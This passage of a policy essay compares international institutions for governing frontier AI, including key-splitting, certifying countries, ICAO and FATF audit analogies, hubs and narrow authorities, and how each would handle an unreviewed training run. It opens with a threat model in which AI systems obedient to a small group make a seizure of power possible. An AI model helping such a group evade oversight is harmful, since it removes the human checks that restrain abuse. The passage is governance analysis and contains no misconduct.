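### Restraining a powerful authority

A captured scientific panel can mislead governments, while an authority that controlled the strongest AI could ignore them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why this danger might be new. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. If AI systems can do that work and obey a small group, mass refusal would no longer stop a seizure of power.

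The worry applies most directly to a joint laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. An agency that only inspects other people's models would not control such a system, but it could still stop one country's project while overlooking another's, or pass on secrets. The second abuse has a precedent in the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, which the United States used in the 1990s as cover for spying on the Iraqi government. After newspapers revealed this in 1999, the Security Council replaced the inspectorate with one whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments.

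One proposed safeguard is to split control, so that several parties must each use a key before the authority can run a system or shut one down. ICANN already requires at least three of seven trusted people to attend before it unlocks the cryptographic key that protects the internet's master list of names. Suppose an AI authority has five keyholders, and each has a 10% chance of going along with an abuse and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate action. If any three keys are enough, abuses and wrongful blocks each have about a 0.9% chance of succeeding. If all five are necessary, abuse becomes almost impossible, but at least one keyholder wrongly blocks 41% of legitimate actions. The calculation assumes the keyholders decide independently. If three of them are allies who always act together, the chance of abuse under the three-key rule rises to 10%. Splitting the keys also doesn't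 prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model.

Rotating inspectors makes it harder for a company to befriend or bribe them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives this some support. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed. Frontier AI also has so few companies and qualified inspectors that rotated inspectors would soon meet the same people again.

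Published votes would let citizens see what their governments supported, but they would also let a powerful country check that a government it had paid for its vote voted as agreed. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the Security Council. A secret ballot makes such a bargain harder to enforce but also hides a representative's vote from the public at home. Publishing the reasons for a decision and the evidence behind it, with security details removed, partly avoids this conflict.

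Judicial review would let a company or country challenge an order before judges whom the authority doesn't control. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a treaty would have to provide for such review. The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, shows what can happen without it. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets without giving him a hearing. The EU's highest court annulled the European measure against him in 2008 because he had no chance to defend himself. The Council appointed an ombudsperson to review such listings from 2010, and took Kadi off the list in 2012.

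An AI company under a mistaken shutdown order could go bankrupt while waiting seven years for a favourable ruling. A treaty could let the authority stop a model at once but require a court to confirm the order within, say, 30 days. In Kadi's case the effective check came from a court outside the UN system, and a fully centralised legal order would have had no such court. But that check also created a legal conflict, because European governments owed one duty to the Security Council and another to their own judges.

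## Designs that divide the work

In the Kadi case, a European court could correct a UN committee's mistake because no single institution held all the power. Mixed designs divide power on purpose by giving a central body some tasks and leaving the rest to others. Proposals for AI include four main kinds: a framework treaty that members add to later, a certificate for countries whose regulators pass an audit, a light hub that connects existing bodies, and a strong authority limited to the gravest risks.

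### A framework treaty with later protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets a goal, a schedule of meetings and a secretariat, but few firm duties. Its members then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties with specific rules, and each state decides which to ratify. The ozone regime began this way. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 provided for cooperation on research but required no cuts in any chemical. The Montreal Protocol introduced mandatory cuts 30 months later.

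Climate negotiators used the same format as ozone negotiators, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Chesterman calls the ozone protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, and treats climate as a warning that governments may fail to act even when the science is fairly clear. The shared format can't explain this difference. Ozone negotiators had an easier task because a few companies made the harmful chemicals and could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no harmless substitute.

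An AI framework convention could define terms, require governments to report serious incidents and hold a yearly meeting. Protocols could then cover testing, chips or funding for poorer countries. Each protocol's members would set its rules, choose who checks compliance and agree on penalties that apply only to them. A reluctant government could therefore join the framework and stay in the discussion without accepting a limit on training. But governments might sign the framework and never agree on a demanding protocol.

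### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards for AI developers, models and data centres.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator inspects the companies there. A country that lacks the expertise can ask the organisation to do the inspections.
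3. The organisation audits each country to see whether it has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
4. Members refuse to import AI products from countries that fail, and can also refuse to sell them AI chips.

In one version, countries would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers who trained frontier models.

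National inspectors would examine the code, so a country with leading developers would not have to show those developers' secrets to foreigners. Trager and colleagues see this as a major advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA. They admit that secrets could still leak while the organisation is writing its standards, since good standards may require knowledge of the newest methods.

The design also addresses a common weakness of sanctions: each trading partner would rather leave them to the others. Members could make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues warn that, under this rule, the departure of a key state could lead other members to leave too. Suppose that the United States accounts for half of the world market for AI products, the other members for 40%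 and non-members for 10%. While the United States is a member, a country that leaves gives up most of the market to trade freely with a tenth of it. If the United States leaves, non-members account for 60% of the market, and the remaining members have a reason to follow.

The proposed import ban is too broad. It would cover goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, but a customs officer can't tell whether a furniture designer used an uncertified model. A workable ban would probably have to be limited to AI models and services.

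Agreeing on what to license would also take time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and South Korea's threshold is ten times higher. Faveri and colleagues also want certification to link separate national rules, but this works only if the countries agree on what is being certified.

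### What aviation audits achieved

Aviation is one of the models for this proposal. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them. By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. Its auditors used a list of 790 questions, and a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which they rated it satisfactory.

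ICAO can't ban an airline, but governments can. The United States assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards. After Malaysia failed its assessment in 2019, its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, according to the FAA.

Countries' scores in aviation safety oversight audits have improved slowly. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average for 159 countries of 62.5% in 2014 and 68.7% in 2024. Among countries audited more than once, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. A country that passes an AI audit could likewise be much weaker by the next one.

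The scores for individual parts of a safety system matter more for AI than the average score does. ICAO divides a safety system into eight elements, and over the decade governments improved more at setting up regulators than at using them. Scores for the five elements that cover laws, regulations, agencies, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points. Scores for the three that cover licensing, surveillance and the correction of known problems rose by only about 3.7. Correcting known problems had the lowest score, 57%, up just two points.

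Individual countries can improve quickly. Nigeria scored 70.1% in 2023, and Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that its score reached 91.5% after ICAO checked its corrections in April 2026. Fatal accidents have become much rarer worldwide since the audits began in 1999. But ICAO partly credits better technology and other safety measures, and nobody can say how much the audits contributed.

The programme has trouble with uncooperative governments. At the end of 2024, six states, including Russia, had nine unresolved serious safety concerns between them, according to ICAO (2025). Many Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the war in Ukraine, so a bad audit could do Russia little further harm. Between 2022 and 2024, states also asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's separate security audits.

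### What a place on the grey list costs

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and reviews whether countries meet them. It puts countries that have promised to fix serious gaps on a "grey list" and uncooperative ones on a blacklist. Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, but Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that banks and investors penalise listed countries by limiting their access to capital. This kind of market enforcement requires a credible assessor and countries that compete for investment.

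Researchers disagree about the size of the penalty. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, a figure quoted in Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose*. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) compared money flows just before and after each listing and tracked them over longer periods. They found that bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that countries recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. Several earlier studies they review, including one of 38 tax havens, found little or no effect.

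Lagarda and Verastegui point out that none of this shows that grey-listing reduces money laundering. An AI organisation could likewise persuade countries to pass its audits without making their models safer.

At least 18 official US allies have been on FATF's grey list, according to Lawfare, so FATF isn't simply an American tool. But Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses from grey-listing were concentrated in emerging economies and the economies most open to trade and foreign capital. An AI grey list would probably put much more pressure on a small country that wants data centres than on the United States or China.

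### A light hub for existing bodies

A hub gives existing institutions shared evidence and a place to coordinate, but leaves decisions and inspections to them. Its strongest sanction is to publish what it knows about a violator. The UN Advisory Body's 2024 report proposed such a design. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued the same year, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the world should expect a regime complex for AI instead of one dominant institution.

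Governments have created the UN version's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, but left standards to existing organisations and have made less progress on the proposed fund. Chesterman, who was the Advisory Body's principal researcher, writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious in 2024.

Child protection featured prominently in the co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept. Child protection is a sensible place to begin, but agreement on it is little evidence that governments could agree on frontier training.

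A hub could do more without gaining the power to give orders. *International AI Institutions* describes a 2023 proposal by Geoff Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of the most important systems. With these records, a safety institute in Kenya could check whether a model it was testing had already caused an incident in Japan.

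### A narrow authority for the gravest risks

Another design gives a central authority real power over a small part of AI governance. A council of member governments would set a danger threshold, and the authority's own inspectors would check everything above it. If they found a violation, the authority could order the developer to stop, and members would cut off chips or trade if the developer refused. National governments would handle everything else. OpenAI proposed roughly this design in 2023.

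Chesterman suggests dividing the work by type of risk. He thinks the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of firm limits on AI that humans could not control or contain. In his view, courts and regulators can deal with bias and ordinary safety problems by applying existing human rights and product liability law. He would add minimum transparency rules so that people can trace an AI system's actions back to a person, company or state.

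A narrow mandate gives companies and governments fewer decisions to fight over and spares most developers from international inspection. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the authority could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of advanced chips.

But the mandate would widen as better algorithms cut the computing power that dangerous training needs. The authority would have to lower its threshold and inspect many more sites, or let such training escape its control.

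### One training run under the four designs

Suppose the members of each scheme have agreed that any training run above 10^26 operations needs an outside safety review. A company in a country that has joined none of the schemes starts such a run without a review. The run uses 26,000 H100 chips in the company's own data centre and will take three months.

| Design | Who might notice | Who may act | Where it breaks |
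|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and protocols | Members' intelligence agencies | Protocol members, through any trade measures they have agreed | The country never accepted the protocol, and the next meeting may come too late |
| Certification | Chip sellers, and the organisation if it tracks chips | Each member, by refusing AI imports and chip sales | The company already has its chips and may not need foreign customers |
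| Light hub | Anyone who passes on a clue | Individual governments | Nobody shares the evidence, or nobody acts on it |
| Narrow authority | Its analysts, using satellites, chip records and members' intelligence | Members, on the council's decision | Inspectors can't enter, and the country can ignore every order |

The best chance to notice the run comes before it starts. At 2025 prices, 26,000 chips cost about $800 million, and the seller would have records of a purchase that large. A narrow authority, or a certification body that tracked chips, would have staff to look for such purchases. Under the other two designs, this might be nobody's job. If the company smuggled in its chips or bought them before the scheme began, the first sign might be its electricity use or the finished model.

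Much of that evidence would come from national intelligence agencies, which are reluctant to share it. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's methods. After the IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme, it began to consider national intelligence, but it kept its own ability to check that intelligence and let only a few staff see the most sensitive material.

A single powerful state might act faster than any of the four designs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China from October 2022 and later extended the limits to other countries that might pass the chips on. If the company had rented its chips from an American cloud provider, the US government might have stopped the run within days. But a single government will act in its own interests, and its action may be crude, like the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to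 switch off two models worldwide.

Once the model is finished, the outcome depends on what the company does with it. If it sells access abroad, certification works best, because the import ban is already in place and doesn't require a vote. If it publishes the weights, none of the four designs can recall them, but a hub could still spread test results and warn hospitals or banks about new kinds of attack. If it gives the model to its own country's army, certification offers little, since Trager and colleagues' plan covers only civilian AI.

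Enforcement is much harder if the non-member is the United States or China. Members that stopped buying American AI and stopped selling the United States parts for its chips could hurt themselves more than they hurt the United States. The four designs are therefore better at holding other countries to rules that the two powers already accept than at imposing rules on either of them.

### Matching designs to functions

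The six functions of AI governance call for different designs, and each match depends on an assumption that could fail:

- A hub suits scientific assessment, because governments can use the same evidence without adopting the same policy. This assumes that developers share their data and governments leave the findings alone.
- Protocols suit the few standards that every country must share, such as a threshold for training. Existing standards bodies can write the rest. This assumes that members can revise the threshold without ratifying it again.
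- Certification suits routine testing and verification, with a narrow authority checking only the largest training runs. This assumes that national regulators do their jobs between audits and that the countries with those runs let inspectors in.
- Certification also suits enforcement, because members can use access to their markets as the penalty. This assumes that the largest markets stay in and the violator needs them.
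- A hub suits incident response. It can pass on a warning within hours, while governments keep the power to act. This assumes that governments and companies report incidents that embarrass them.
- A protocol with its own fund suits benefit-sharing, as in the ozone regime. This assumes that rich countries keep paying.

Combining aid with verification could weaken the verification, because a body that paid for a country's data centre would have a reason to overlook problems when certifying that country. The IAEA faces a similar conflict, since it both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. But poorer countries may accept inspections only in return for aid. Governments could link aid and inspections in one agreement but have separate staff decide on each.

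### Do mixed designs combine the faults of both?

A mixed design could be as slow and expensive as a central agency and still have the gaps of a dispersed system. Aviation gives this criticism some support. ICAO and the United States both pay to assess the same countries. ICAO audits countries' oversight systems rather than individual aircraft designs, so its audits were unlikely to find the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX. An AI organisation that audited only regulators could miss a dangerous model in the same way.

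The duplication also has a benefit, because the United States can still make its own assessment if ICAO's audit is late or too lenient. The greater danger is that two bodies share a task and each assumes the other has done it. A treaty could reduce this danger by naming who does each task and who takes over if they fail. Under certification, the auditors could also retest a few of the models that each national regulator had approved. That would partly address the weakness in ICAO's results, because it would show what the regulator does as well as what its rules require. It would also expose some of the secrets that certification was meant to protect, so countries with leading developers might allow it only on their own premises.

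### Can a hub without powers change anything?

FATF can't fine a country and ICAO can't ground an airline, yet governments work to satisfy both because each organisation publishes judgments about named countries, and banks or other governments may act on those judgments. The UN panel and the Dialogue don't rate countries, so they give banks, companies and governments much less to act on.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows what such ratings might look like by sorting countries into five tiers according to how they govern AI agents. The top tier requires rules, limits on what agents may do, human oversight, traceable behaviour and evidence that regulators have acted. A country can reach the middle tier with agent-specific policies alone. The report also considers how well countries cooperate across borders, for example through joint investigations and rulings on foreign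 AI providers.

Ratings have little effect unless someone has a reason to use them. Banks use FATF's lists because their regulators can punish them for handling criminal money. Chip sellers and cloud companies have no similar duty to check how well a customer's country regulates AI. If the governments of a few large markets imposed one, a hub's ratings could affect where developers get their computing power, even though the hub could not punish anyone itself.
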